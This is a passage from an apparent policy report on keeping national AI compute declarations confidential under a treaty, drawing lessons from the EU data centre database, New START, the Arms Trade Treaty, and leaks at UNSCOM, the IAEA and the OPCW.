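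A treaty secretariat could make a similar choice under pressure, for example by filling in a late declaration to issue the certificate on time. Member states would see only the announcement that the total had reached 800 units. They would need an independent auditor with access to the declarations, or a cryptographic check on the sum, to rely on the announcement.

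## The European Union's data centre database: commercial secrecy under challenge

The IMF can promise central banks secrecy partly because its founding treaty makes its archives inviolable, so no court can order it to open them. Governments and the institutions of the European Union (EU) can't promise as much, because the public has a legal right to request their documents. Since 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has collected figures on individual data centres, the buildings that house AI compute, for a database. It promised to keep those figures confidential, and journalists are now challenging that promise under an environmental treaty.

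### What operators report and what the public sees

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets reporting rules for operators of data centres whose information technology (IT) equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due in September 2024. Operators now report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year, either directly to the Commission's database or through a national scheme.

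| What operators report for each site | What the Commission publishes for each country |
|---|---|
| Name, owner, operator, type and municipality | Number of sites, and how many fall in each size band |
| Installed IT power | Total |
| Energy use | Total, and average efficiency |
| Water use | Total, and average efficiency |
| Renewable energy and reused waste heat | Average shares |
| Backup levels of power and cooling systems | Nothing |
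| Server and storage capacity | Nothing |
| Data traffic | Nothing |

The Commission also publishes the same totals and averages for the EU as a whole. It can see every site's figures, but each member state can see only those for sites on its own territory. This is close to secretariat-only access. Like the HNS Protocol, however, the scheme protects companies rather than countries. The national totals it publishes are the kind of figure a compute treaty might have to hide.

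Article 5(5) of the regulation requires the Commission and the member states concerned to keep all information on individual data centres confidential. It also classifies this information as affecting operators' commercial interests, which gives authorities a ground for refusing requests under the EU laws on access to the institutions' documents and access to environmental information.

The database describes the buildings better than the computers in them. Operators have to rate only the servers installed after the regulation took effect, using a benchmark for ordinary servers. There is no separate figure for AI chips, though consultants to the Commission have proposed one based on the chips' theoretical maximum speed. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, opposes it, partly because AI chips in production often reach only 35 to 45 per cent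 of that speed. This is a reasonable objection to using the figure to rate efficiency, but it matters less for a treaty, which would be based on what the chips could do.

### Countries with few data centres

Under the regulation, the Commission may publish a country's average efficiency for a type or size of data centre only if the category contains at least three sites. The regulation sets no such minimum for the national totals of installed power, energy and water, so these totals could expose individual sites' figures in a country with only one or two reporting sites.

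Even four sites might not be enough to hide one site's figures. Suppose a country has three data centres in the 500 to 1,000 kilowatt band and one in the band above 10 megawatts, and the published total is 43 megawatts. The three small sites must have between 1.5 and 3 megawatts together, so the large one has between 40 and 41.5. The rule would suppress the top band's average efficiency because the band has only one site. But the Commission weights the national average by energy use, so the large site's efficiency would almost entirely determine the national figure.

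The three-site rule also ignores ownership. If one company ran all three sites in a category, the average would describe that company alone.

### How the secrecy clause arose

The regulation fills in the details of the EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive. Article 12 of the directive requires member states to make data centre operators publish information about their energy performance, except where trade secret or confidentiality laws protect it. The directive also requires the Commission to run a database that is public only in aggregated form.

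The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation on the first phase of the establishment* (December 2023) already limited publication to national and EU totals and averages. But it had no confidentiality clause, so a journalist or competitor could still have requested the figures behind the totals, and the authorities would have had to consider the request under the ordinary rules.

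Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE commented on the draft in early 2024. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law*, an investigation by Schmidt and Joyner (2026) for the journalism organisation Investigate Europe, reports that both proposed the same new provision, which would make all information on individual data centres confidential. The Commission added it almost word for word to the final text in March 2024. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, which describes research by two campaign groups, compares the texts and finds that the Commission also adopted an introductory paragraph justifying the clause. DIGITALEUROPE had told the Commission it was worried about access requests from competitors and non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

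Microsoft told Investigate Europe that it supported greater transparency and was taking steps to increase openness while protecting confidential business information. DIGITALEUROPE did not reply. The Commission said confidentiality had always been part of its proposal, and an unnamed official added that, as usual, the Commission had analysed the comments and adopted a text reflecting them.

The Commission's answer is partly right, since the draft never provided for publishing figures for individual sites. But the new clause also gave officials a standing reason to refuse requests for them. In early 2025 a senior Commission official reminded national authorities by email that they were obliged to keep the figures confidential.

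Although the matching wording shows where the clause came from, the companies' reasons may still have been good, and some of them would apply just as well to a compute treaty.

### The case for secrecy

The companies' main argument is about competition. DIGITALEUROPE says a site's total energy use reveals its scale, and that rivals could use it to work out computing capacity and details of the customer base. Some figures that look harmless are revealing in combination. Water usage effectiveness, for example, is the amount of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of energy that its IT equipment consumes. Anyone who knows this ratio and the site's total water use can calculate

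IT energy = total water use ÷ water usage effectiveness

If a site used 50 million litres of water in a year at 0.5 litres per kilowatt-hour, its equipment consumed 100 million kilowatt-hours, an average load of about 11.4 megawatts. If each AI chip and its share of the server drew, say, 1.5 kilowatts, that load could run about 7,600 chips all year. A competitor who repeated the calculation each year could follow the site's expansion without seeing its purchase orders.

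Publication is harder for colocation data centres, where a landlord provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The landlord has to report on the whole site, so it needs figures that tenants may regard as secret even from the landlord. If its contracts promise tenants confidentiality, it can't publish the site's figures without risking a breach. Where one tenant fills the building, publishing the site's energy use would largely reveal that tenant's.

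The regulation lets landlords collect tenants' data anonymously. In the first two reporting rounds, it also let them estimate server capacity and state how much of the floor area their figures covered. DIGITALEUROPE wants the Commission to run a platform where landlords and tenants could each enter data without seeing the other's. The association also wants to abolish national databases because it considers some too poorly protected for sensitive information.

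Physical security is another argument for secrecy. Each entry combines a site's name and municipality with the backup level of its power and cooling systems. A saboteur could use these details to find sites where one failed component would stop the servers, and a leak of the whole database would expose such sites across much of Europe. The leak would be serious for data centres that serve hospitals, banks or armed forces.

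These are good reasons for withholding some of the data, but the clause covers all of it. A site's annual water use would be of little help to a saboteur. Article 5(5) even treats cooling degree days, a measure of how hot the local weather was, as confidential commercial information, although the regulation requires operators to take the figures they report from open sources. Kristina Irion, an information law scholar at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection. Companies reply that they would then have to defend the same secrets repeatedly in several countries. That is a real burden, but a short list of protected items would avoid much of it.

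### Whether secrecy brought in more reports

People close to the Commission told Investigate Europe that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting, despite their legal duty, if it published figures for each site. Most have not reported even with the promise of secrecy. By the EU's own count, about 770 data centres had reported, or 36 per cent of those eligible. The Commission considered only 80 per cent of the reported data accurate and reliable. If the errors were spread evenly, it had usable data for about 29 per cent of eligible sites.

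The Dutch data also have a large gap. *Most major Dutch data centres keep energy usage secret* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government agency collecting the data lists 104 data centres, while the industry association counted 186 commercial ones at the end of 2025. Both counts cover sites of at least 500 kilowatts. The agency's list is therefore missing at least 82 sites, or 44 per cent of the association's count, which leaves out data centres that banks, hospitals and other organisations run for themselves.

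Many of the reports that did arrive were incomplete. In the first round, operators could leave out several indicators, including energy and water use, if they explained the technical reasons. DIGITALEUROPE itself describes the first round as incomplete and inconsistent across member states. It also points out that operators can report IT power as either the demand of their installed equipment or the maximum the building can support. The regulation allows the second measure only where an operator can't determine the first, but Germany requires a version of the second. A site with 6 megawatts of servers in a building designed for 10 could therefore be reported as either 6 or 10 megawatts. In a treaty count, the choice of measure alone could determine whether the total reached the threshold.

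It is hard to say whether secrecy raised the reporting rate, because the clause was already in force when the first reports were due. Without it, the rate might have been lower than 36 per cent. The Netherlands provides only weak evidence. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, says the country discloses more than most EU members, and figures the Dutch agency published in 2026 show that Microsoft's largest data centre there uses 1 per cent of the country's electricity. Yet the agency lists 56 per cent of the commercial sites, compared with the EU's 36 per cent. The two rates have different denominators and may cover different years, and the Dutch authorities may be better at getting operators to report. Still, the comparison does not support the fear that openness deters operators from reporting.

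The low rate suggests that a compute treaty shouldn't rely on confidentiality alone to produce honest declarations. Before a government can declare its national compute, it has to find the data centres and make their owners report. Confidentiality might make owners less reluctant, but it doesn't give them a reason to report.

### The challenge under the Aarhus Convention

The EU and all its member states are parties to the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public the right to obtain environmental information, take part in environmental decisions and go to court over them. Authorities may withhold information to protect commercial confidentiality, but they must interpret this exception narrowly and consider the public interest in disclosure. The protection is weakest for information about emissions.

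The legal objection to Article 5(5) is that it decides confidentiality in advance for every data centre and every indicator. Ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. One of them, Jerzy Jendrośka, spent 19 years on the committee that oversees compliance with the Convention and could not recall a comparable case. Joyner and Schmidt (2026) report in *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* that 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission in May 2026 to delete the clause, which they called "unlawful". The regulation also conflicts with the directive it implements, because the directive makes publication the rule and secrecy the exception, and the regulation reverses this for individual sites.

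Reporters working with Lighthouse Reports tested the clause by requesting the full set of indicators in all 27 member states and a sample from the Commission (Lighthouse Reports, *Data Centre Silence*, 2026). Most authorities refused. According to Gore-Langton, some said they didn't have the data and others cited commercial confidentiality.

In September 2026 the newsroom took the matter to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is breaching all three sets of rights, and that residents can't take a meaningful part in a decision about a new data centre if they can't find out how much water and power existing ones use.

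The Commission's strongest defence is probably that the directive calls for a database that is public only in aggregated form and protects trade secrets. The Commission could also argue that electricity use is not an emission from the data centre, since most of the resulting pollution comes from power stations elsewhere. That argument would be harder to make for waste heat or exhaust from backup generators. The committee can only make findings and recommendations, so it can't strike down an EU regulation, though the EU would find an adverse finding awkward to ignore.

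Meanwhile, the Commission has moved towards publishing a little more. In March 2026 it released a draft, *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), that would give every reporting data centre a public label. The draft kept the confidentiality clause but exempted the information on the label, in the form shown there. According to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), a law firm's summary of the revised July draft, sites will receive grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The labels will also include other information, such as where the energy comes from and whether the site is ready to supply waste heat.

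The Commission adopted the scheme on 21 September 2026, subject to two months' scrutiny by the Parliament and the member states' governments. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels should appear in 2027. The grades are based on ratios, so a 1-megawatt site and a 100-megawatt site can receive the same ones. This meets the industry's concern about revealing scale, but Lighthouse Reports wants the actual amounts of power, water and heat.

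Outsiders are also publishing their own estimates without waiting for the official figures. On 3 December 2026 Investigate Europe and its partners released estimates for about 2,900 active and planned data centres in 32 countries. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) say in *Revealed* that they used commercial sources, operators' statements, national databases, planning documents and satellite images. About 800 of the sites are only planned. The roughly 2,100 active ones are nearly three times the 770 in the EU's count of reporting sites, though the estimates cover more countries. They are surely less accurate than meter readings, but a foreign intelligence service could presumably do at least as well.

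### When other laws require disclosure

A compute treaty would be most exposed to this kind of challenge at the national level. Its secretariat's archives could be inviolable, like the IMF's. But before state B can declare 170 units, one of its ministries has to collect figures from companies, and B's own laws on access to information apply to the ministry's copy. National rules in the EU already diverge from its promise of secrecy. DIGITALEUROPE complains that France, Spain and Italy require operators to publish site figures on their own websites unless they can justify an exemption, so figures that are confidential in the Commission's database can still be made public.

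B could probably refuse a request for its chip count, which is not obviously environmental information. Electricity use more clearly is, and analysts can use it to estimate B's compute fairly closely. Suppose a unit of compute draws 10 megawatts, B's data centres have 3,000 megawatts of IT power, and analysts estimate that 55 to 60 per cent of that power runs AI chips. They can then place B's compute between 165 and 180 units. If B is in the EU, the Commission already publishes its total IT power.

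Transparency laws might hurt A even if they don't apply to it. The United States and China, which have the most compute, are not parties to the Aarhus Convention. But if other members' laws exposed the holdings of B, C, D and E, anyone could subtract those from a published total to find A's. A would therefore have reason to examine the other members' information laws before ratifying.

Negotiators could put confidentiality on firmer legal ground than Article 5(5) does. Under the EU's law on access to documents, an overriding public interest in disclosure can defeat a claim of commercial confidentiality, but not one based on defence, public security or international relations. A national compute figure declared under a treaty would fit those protected categories better than data on a company's water use. This would help only with documents held by EU institutions. National laws differ, and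 the Aarhus Convention requires its security exceptions to be read narrowly too. A new treaty also could not release its members from their Aarhus duties towards countries that had not joined the new treaty.

The simplest way to keep military sites secret is to leave them out of the database. The March 2026 draft exempts data centres from all reporting if they exclusively support defence and civil protection. A compute treaty that copied this exemption would omit some of the compute that other governments care about most, and a state could lower its declared total by moving chips into exempt data centres.

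A treaty could instead require each state to pass a law protecting the figures before it submits its first declaration. The law would have to cover the companies' returns and the ministry's working papers as well as the final number. It would also need to specify which items are secret and why, because a blanket clause like Article 5(5) is open to the kind of challenge the Commission now faces. If a court later struck the law down, the state could not take back figures already made public, so governments would want to settle any doubts about the law's validity before collecting the data.

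## What states have disclosed about their weapons: New START and the Arms Trade Treaty

Data centre operators want to keep their figures from competitors and campaigners, but a government that declares its compute may also reveal to a rival what its armed forces could draw on. Weapons treaties are therefore better evidence of what governments would accept. For twelve years under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other detailed figures on their nuclear forces and published only a few totals. Under the Arms Trade Treaty, more than a hundred governments have to report their arms exports and imports, and each decides whether to make its report public.

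### What the two nuclear powers told each other

New START, which covered long-range nuclear weapons, took effect on 5 February 2011. Its text, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, limited each country to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Each side had seven years to meet these limits.

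Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their forces twice a year. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* describes an extensive database of the numbers, types and locations of the weapons covered. Between exchanges, each side notified the other of changes through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a government office for such messages. Inspectors from each country could visit the other's bases to check the declared figures, including the number of warheads on deployed missiles.

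The public got much less. The nuclear analyst Hans Kristensen noted in *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* that the first fact sheet contained "just six numbers", whereas the earlier START treaty had produced extensive tables. The February 2011 figures below come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting*, and the March 2012 figures come from the US Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012).

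| Published total | US, 2011 | US, 2012 | Russia, 2011 | Russia, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 812 | 521 | 494 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,800 | 1,737 | 1,537 | 1,492 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 1,124 | 1,040 | 865 | 881 |

Readers can work out by subtraction from these totals that Russia had 344 non-deployed launchers and bombers in 2011 and 387 a year later. But the totals don't show how many of its missiles were SS-18s, the heaviest type.

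The warhead totals also depend on a counting rule. The two sides counted the actual warheads on each missile but only one for each deployed bomber, although a bomber can carry many more. A compute treaty would need a similar rule for converting chips into chip-equivalents, and the rule would have to be public for anyone to interpret the totals properly.

Article VII determines what each government may publish.

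| Data | Who may publish it |
|---|---|
| The three totals for each country | Either government, without asking the other |
| Other data on a country's own weapons | That country |
| Other data received from the other side | Either government, once both have agreed |
| Geographic coordinates, unique identifiers and site diagrams | Nobody, unless both have agreed |

Under New START, each government gave its main nuclear rival information that it withheld from its own citizens. Publishing the information would have revealed more to third countries and saboteurs than it did to the rival, whose satellites could already see many of the missile silos and bomber bases.

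### Why neither side needed a secretariat

New START had no permanent staff to receive declarations. The two governments sent their data directly to each other and took disagreements to a joint body, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. This worked partly because nobody had to certify a combined total of the two countries' weapons. Each limit applied to each country separately, and the treaty took effect when the two exchanged their instruments of ratification.

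The exchange was also roughly even. Both countries had far more nuclear weapons than anyone else, accepted identical limits and disclosed the same kinds of information. If one withheld its data, the other could do the same, which gave both a reason to keep reporting. Each could check the other's figures through inspections and its own satellites, and Article X forbade the other to interfere with those satellites or to hide weapons in ways that impeded verification.

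Compute offers much less of this symmetry. If A and B in the five-state example swapped figures, A would reveal 600 units and learn of B's 170. An exchange among all five would need ten bilateral swaps, and four other governments would learn A's figure. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't count the chips inside. A direct swap might still suit two states of similar size that already watched each other closely. They could then jointly tell the other members that they held at least some agreed amount, but the others would have to believe that the two had not colluded to overstate it.

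### Suspension and expiry

The data exchange lasted as long as both governments thought it served them. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of the treaty for refusing to facilitate inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research and advocacy group. In late February President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and Russia stopped sharing data without formally leaving the treaty. The treaty allows withdrawal with three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" behind the decision, but its articles have no provision for suspension.

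The United States responded in kind by withholding its own data updates, a step that NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* lists among the US countermeasures. Washington did publish its three totals again in May 2023, as Article VII allowed, and called on Russia to do the same. Publishing them gave away little, because it had released the same totals for years. Its only leverage was the detailed data, which it withheld.

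New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by at most five years. The two governments used that extension in 2021, so the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, three years after the data exchange had stopped.

Neither side could take back what it had already disclosed. The articles do not specify whether the limits on publication continue after the treaty expires, which matters more for the coordinates of fixed silos than for missile data that go out of date. A compute treaty should state that its confidentiality rules continue after it ends and still bind a state that withdraws.

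### China's argument that openness favours the strong

China was never part of New START and does not publish how many nuclear warheads it has. In its national reports under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chinese government has said that nuclear transparency should be voluntary, take account of countries' different security situations and leave no country less secure. Chinese diplomats also argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and point to China's 1964 promise never to use nuclear weapons first. In July 2020 Fu Cong, then head of arms control at the foreign ministry, said China would gladly join talks with the United States and Russia if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level.

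Uncertainty about the number and location of its missiles protects a weaker state, while a stronger state can survive an attack whether or not its numbers are public. Suppose the weaker state has 100 missiles, and the stronger one expects to destroy 95 per cent of those it knows about in a surprise attack. If the stronger state knows that there are exactly 100 and where they are, it expects five to survive. If there might be another 50 that it has not found, it must plan for up to 55.

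American officials reply that secrecy makes other governments assume the worst and build more weapons, which leaves the weaker side no safer. The state in the example could also declare 150 missiles without giving their locations, and most of its protection comes from the attacker not knowing where the extra missiles are. This answer is only partly convincing, because an attacker who knows the total also knows when to stop looking. The case for secrecy weakens as the smaller arsenal grows, since a state with many hundreds of missiles would have some left after almost any attack.

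New START shows that two countries with similar arsenals will exchange figures. This is consistent with China's view that countries with unequal arsenals should not have to, so the treaty can't settle the dispute.

Applied to compute, China's argument suggests that B might object more strongly than A to declaring its figure, although A has the largest figure and has so far seemed to have the most to lose. B's declaration of 170 units would show A how far ahead it is and, if A restricts chip exports to B, how well the restrictions are working. The military part of China's argument applies less well to compute, because there is no equivalent of a surprise attack that depends on knowing the number of chips. B's weaker bargaining position would be enough reason for it to prefer a minimum or a cryptographic proof to an exact declaration.

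### How governments keep arms trade reports private

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 2013, regulates international sales of conventional weapons, from rifles to warships. Under Article 13(3), each member must report its exports and imports for the previous calendar year to the treaty's secretariat by 31 May. The secretariat distributes the reports to the other members. The article allows a state to leave "commercially sensitive or national security information" out of its report.

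A state reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) can limit both what it reports and who reads it. On the ATT Secretariat's *Annual Reporting Template* (2021), the state ticks a box to show whether the public may see its report on exports, and another for imports. If it ticks "No", the secretariat posts the report in a members-only part of its website. The state also ticks a box to show whether it has withheld sensitive data, and the form invites but does not require an explanation. Privacy appears to be the default, because the ATT Secretariat's *How to submit a report* asks states to tell the secretariat if they want publication.

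A private report still goes to every other member of the Arms Trade Treaty, as declarations do under the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* (Stohl and Bramlett, 2025) lists China among the 67 members that had filed every report they owed, and among the ten that had only ever filed privately. China stopped publishing its civil plutonium figures, but it does give data on its arms trade to more than a hundred other governments. However, neither the United States nor Russia belongs to the Arms Trade Treaty, and outsiders cannot see how much China leaves out.

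### How much the public can still read

The treaty secretariat's latest count, Nijs's *Status of Reporting* (2026), dates from 27 August 2026. The last column below combines its two percentages to estimate the share of all required reports that the public can read.

| Year covered | Kept private (% of reports filed) | Never filed (% of reports due) | Public (% of reports due) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8 | 13 | 80 |
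| 2016 | 12 | 21 | 70 |
| 2017 | 15 | 25 | 64 |
| 2018 | 22 | 22 | 61 |
| 2019 | 29 | 23 | 55 |
| 2020 | 35 | 25 | 49 |
| 2021 | 34 | 27 | 48 |
| 2022 | 33 | 27 | 49 |
| 2023 | 30 | 28 | 50 |
| 2024 | 31 | 31 | 48 |
| 2025 | 30 | 39 | 43 |

The figures for 2025 will improve because many states file late. The share of private reports rose more than fourfold in five years and then levelled off. In July 2026, the *Chair's Report to CSP12* (2026) from the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting noted a "renewed rise" in private reports, but the rise was a single percentage point in the August figures.

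The Arms Trade Treaty's membership has almost doubled, and the number of reports due grew from 61 for 2015 to 113 for 2024. The number of public reports hardly changed over the same period, rising from about 49 to about 54.

Public reports have also become less informative. Costa and Holtom (2026) found in *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* that 17 states had switched at least once from itemised small arms data to combined figures, and that another seven always combined them. At the United Nations' *Launch of the 2026 Arms Trade Treaty Monitor report* (2026), a researcher from the ATT Monitor, a civil society project, explained that it calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it is public, separates the types of weapon, names the trading partners, distinguishes licences from deliveries and gives quantities or values. Almost half the reports for 2015 met this standard.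 For 2024, only 23 per cent of member states submitted a report that did, according to *Agenda Item 6* (2026), a statement by Control Arms, the campaign coalition behind the project.

### Why the private share grew

New members account for much of the fall in filing, as many of them joined without an established system for controlling arms transfers. The working group calculates that, among the 61 states required to report for 2015, 83 per cent had filed their 2024 reports by March 2026, compared with 68 per cent overall. That is close to the 87 per cent of the same group that filed for 2015.

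They explain only part of the move to privacy. Of the 22 states that Stohl and Bramlett list as filing privately for 2024, eleven had never published a report and the other eleven had published at least one. Some states have moved back towards openness. Finland reported publicly for seven years, made its 2022 report private, published only its exports for 2023 and published everything for 2024. Greece returned to public reports after six private ones.

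States rarely give their reasons for keeping reports private. In a survey described in the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025), some mentioned security or sensitive information, some cited an obligation under another agreement, and some had made a mistake. A state's choice can also change just because a different official fills in the form. *Transparency and reporting, and use of information* (2026), from the British government conference centre Wilton Park, adds political sensitivity and a lack of administrative capacity as barriers to reporting in general.

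Secrecy can't have been the only motive for filing privately. Of the 42 states that had done so at least once, 19 had also sent a public report to the United Nations arms register for the same year. States report similar information to the register, but figures on small arms are voluntary there, so a state could have withheld them.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came too late to explain the rise, because reports for 2020 had been due in May 2021. The war has had more effect on the contents of public reports. Fifteen of the 50 states that published a report for 2024 indicated that they had withheld something. Poland left out its donations to Ukraine, the Netherlands withheld the number of F-16 aircraft it had sent, and Belgium withheld the number of Sidewinder missiles. These governments generally favour openness, but they stopped giving numbers that might have helped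 an enemy.

The option to report privately may have brought in states that would otherwise have reported nothing. For 2015, 58 members reported small arms transfers under the Arms Trade Treaty, while 23 countries reported them to the voluntary United Nations register. But the treaty legally requires reports, which could explain the whole difference. Nearly a third of the reports due for 2024 are missing even though any state could have kept its report from the public, so privacy is not enough to get reports from states held back by neglect or a shortage of staff.

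### Withheld data and withdrawal in a compute treaty

A compute threshold could still work if states left out some sensitive data, because omissions can only make the declared total too low. If A left out 100 units of military compute, the declared total would still be 870, enough for a certificate. As with bands, though, the five states together can leave out no more than 170 units if they are to get the certificate, and each might wait for the others to declare more. Letting states omit data would be dangerous once the treaty limited its members' compute, because omitted chips would escape the limit.

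The choice of who may read the figures is harder to leave to individual states. When a country publishes its arms exports, it reveals some of its customers' imports but usually not a rival's total. If the sum of compute were published, each smaller state that released its own figure would make A's easier to calculate. The members would therefore need one publication rule for everyone, and they should write the default into the treaty. If they left it to a tick-box, their practice could change considerably within five years, as it did under the Arms Trade Treaty.

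They also need to decide what happens when a state stops reporting after a quarrel. If the treaty required a single count, A's later silence would not affect a certificate the secretariat had already issued. If it required yearly counts and a minimum of 800 units, dropping A would leave 370 and end the treaty, so A could end it by withholding one form. Continuing to count A's last figure would prevent that, but the other four would then be bound because of a number that nobody could still check. A grace period of about a year would give them time to negotiate, and if A had not resumed reporting by the end, they could vote on whether to continue without it.

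## Leaks and intrusions at international inspectorates

A state that declares its compute has to trust the secretariat's staff, computers and building, even if no other state may see its figure. Since the 1990s, intelligence services, hackers, dissatisfied inspectors and member governments have all got confidential information out of international inspectorates, or tried to. None of the cases below involved a national total of the kind a compute treaty would collect, but most of their causes would also be present at a compute treaty's secretariat.

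### UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. Governments lent it many of its experts. The United States also gave it intelligence, as UN resolutions had asked states to do.

In January 1999 American newspapers revealed that intelligence had also flowed from UNSCOM, the UN inspectorate in Iraq, to the United States. A *Washington Post* article cites US and UN officials as saying that the United States had monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's innermost security forces, on and off, for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed. According to the Arms Control Association, an American research group, the United States passed the parts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman and his American deputy and kept the rest.

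Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that Clinton administration officials called this a by-product of the inspections. That is partly plausible, because the units that hid Iraq's weapons also guarded its president. But according to a later *Washington Post* report, which CBS News summarised, American agents had also rigged UNSCOM's equipment and offices, without permission, to intercept ordinary military communications. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, alleged that nine CIA officials were on one inspection team in 1996, but he did not offer proof of all his claims.

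The United States faced no penalty. A UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible instead of experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. By then Iraq was blocking all inspections, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

In this case, the inspections themselves gave one member state access it would not otherwise have had, so nobody had to steal a file. Inspectors who visited A's data centres to check its 600 units could likewise learn about its suppliers, customers and military users. The panel's remedy would be harder to apply to compute, because many of the people who can assess an AI data centre work for companies or governments in the states that own the most chips. If the secretariat hired them permanently, they might still hope to return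 to their old employers.

### Break-ins at the IAEA and the OPCW

In November 2012 an unknown group calling itself Parastoo posted the contact details of more than 100 experts who worked with the IAEA. Two days later the Agency acknowledged that someone had hacked one of its servers, according to AP's *UN nuclear agency reports being hacked* (2012). The group wanted the experts to sign a petition for an investigation of Israel's nuclear activities.

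DW's *Hackers steal atomic contacts* (2012) reported that the Agency said the data came from "an old server that was shut down some time ago". The Agency opened an investigation. Arms Control Wonk's *IAEA Hacking* (2012) adds that nobody had wiped the machine. Parastoo soon claimed to have also broken into a newer server. In The Forward's *Hackers Claim To Have ‘Confidential’ IAEA Information*, the arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis suggests that the stolen data concerned peaceful uses of nuclear energy, not inspections. The damage was therefore probably small, but the IAEA had kept data on a machine it no longer used and learned of the theft only when the thieves announced it.

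The OPCW faced a more capable opponent, Russian military intelligence. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* reports that on 13 April 2018 Dutch military intelligence, with British help, stopped four Russian officers who were targeting the organisation's headquarters in The Hague. They had parked a car full of electronic equipment beside the building. The Netherlands expelled them. In October it named them publicly, an unusual step according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). The OPCW's Director-General said this was not the first attempt on the organisation.

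Russia was and still is a member of the OPCW and had a right to see other members' declarations, so it presumably wanted something else, perhaps the files on two ongoing investigations that concerned Russia and its ally Syria. A compute secretariat that withheld declarations from its members would give their intelligence services another reason to break in.

The OPCW (2018) thanked the Netherlands and noted that the host country is responsible for protecting the headquarters. An international office of a few dozen people could hardly stop a military intelligence service by itself. But a host that can keep out A's spies may also be able to spy on the secretariat, so A and B would both care a great deal about where it was located.

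### The Douma documents

The OPCW's best-known leak came from inside. In March 2019 its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma a year earlier. Ian Henderson, an inspector who had assisted the team, thought two gas cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have meant that rebels had staged the attack. In May 2019 his assessment appeared on the website of a group that disputed the official account, and from late November WikiLeaks published ten more documents, according to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them right* (2026).

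The inquiry that followed took seven months and never traced the person who had put the assessment online. Outside investigators interviewed 29 people and examined emails and a USB drive. The OPCW report says that Henderson, whom it calls Inspector A, gave the drive to university professors he had recruited against instructions. He told them it held only public material, but it contained files marked Highly Protected. He also showed the assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it, and refused to identify them.

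The second inspector, Brendan Whelan, had left the OPCW in August 2018. The inquiry found that he kept discussing Highly Protected information with staff, some of whom had no need to know it. The OPCW censured Whelan and, by his account, barred him from ever working there again. It had suspended Henderson shortly before his contract ended.

Whelan appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organisation, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the judges ruled that the OPCW had not followed due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. Whelan (2026) writes that the tribunal also ordered the OPCW to reverse the sanction. After more than five years, the OPCW had lost its case against one of the only two people it had found responsible. The ruling covered only procedure and did not address what happened in Douma, which a later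 OPCW investigation blamed on a Syrian air force helicopter.

Whelan's account is partisan, but it shows how a grievance can turn into a leak. He believed that the final report had left out toxicologists' opinion that chlorine had not killed the victims. He wrote to the Director-General in March 2019, but the reply came only in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. The OPCW says that Whelan had agreed in writing to the interim report and had left before the team did most of its analysis. Later evidence favours the OPCW, but employees who think a report is false may look for people who will listen, whether or not they are right.

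A compute secretariat could face the same problem. An official might believe that A holds 400 units, not the 600 it declared, and that the certificate is therefore false. To convince the public, the official would have to reveal A's figure. The treaty could instead let staff take such doubts to an independent auditor cleared to read the declarations.

After the inquiry, the OPCW promised more training, yearly signed statements from staff and a review of its rules. These measures may prevent careless mistakes, but they would probably not have stopped Henderson or Whelan, who had both signed secrecy agreements and whose breaches the OPCW called "deliberate and premeditated".

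### Iran's complaints against the IAEA

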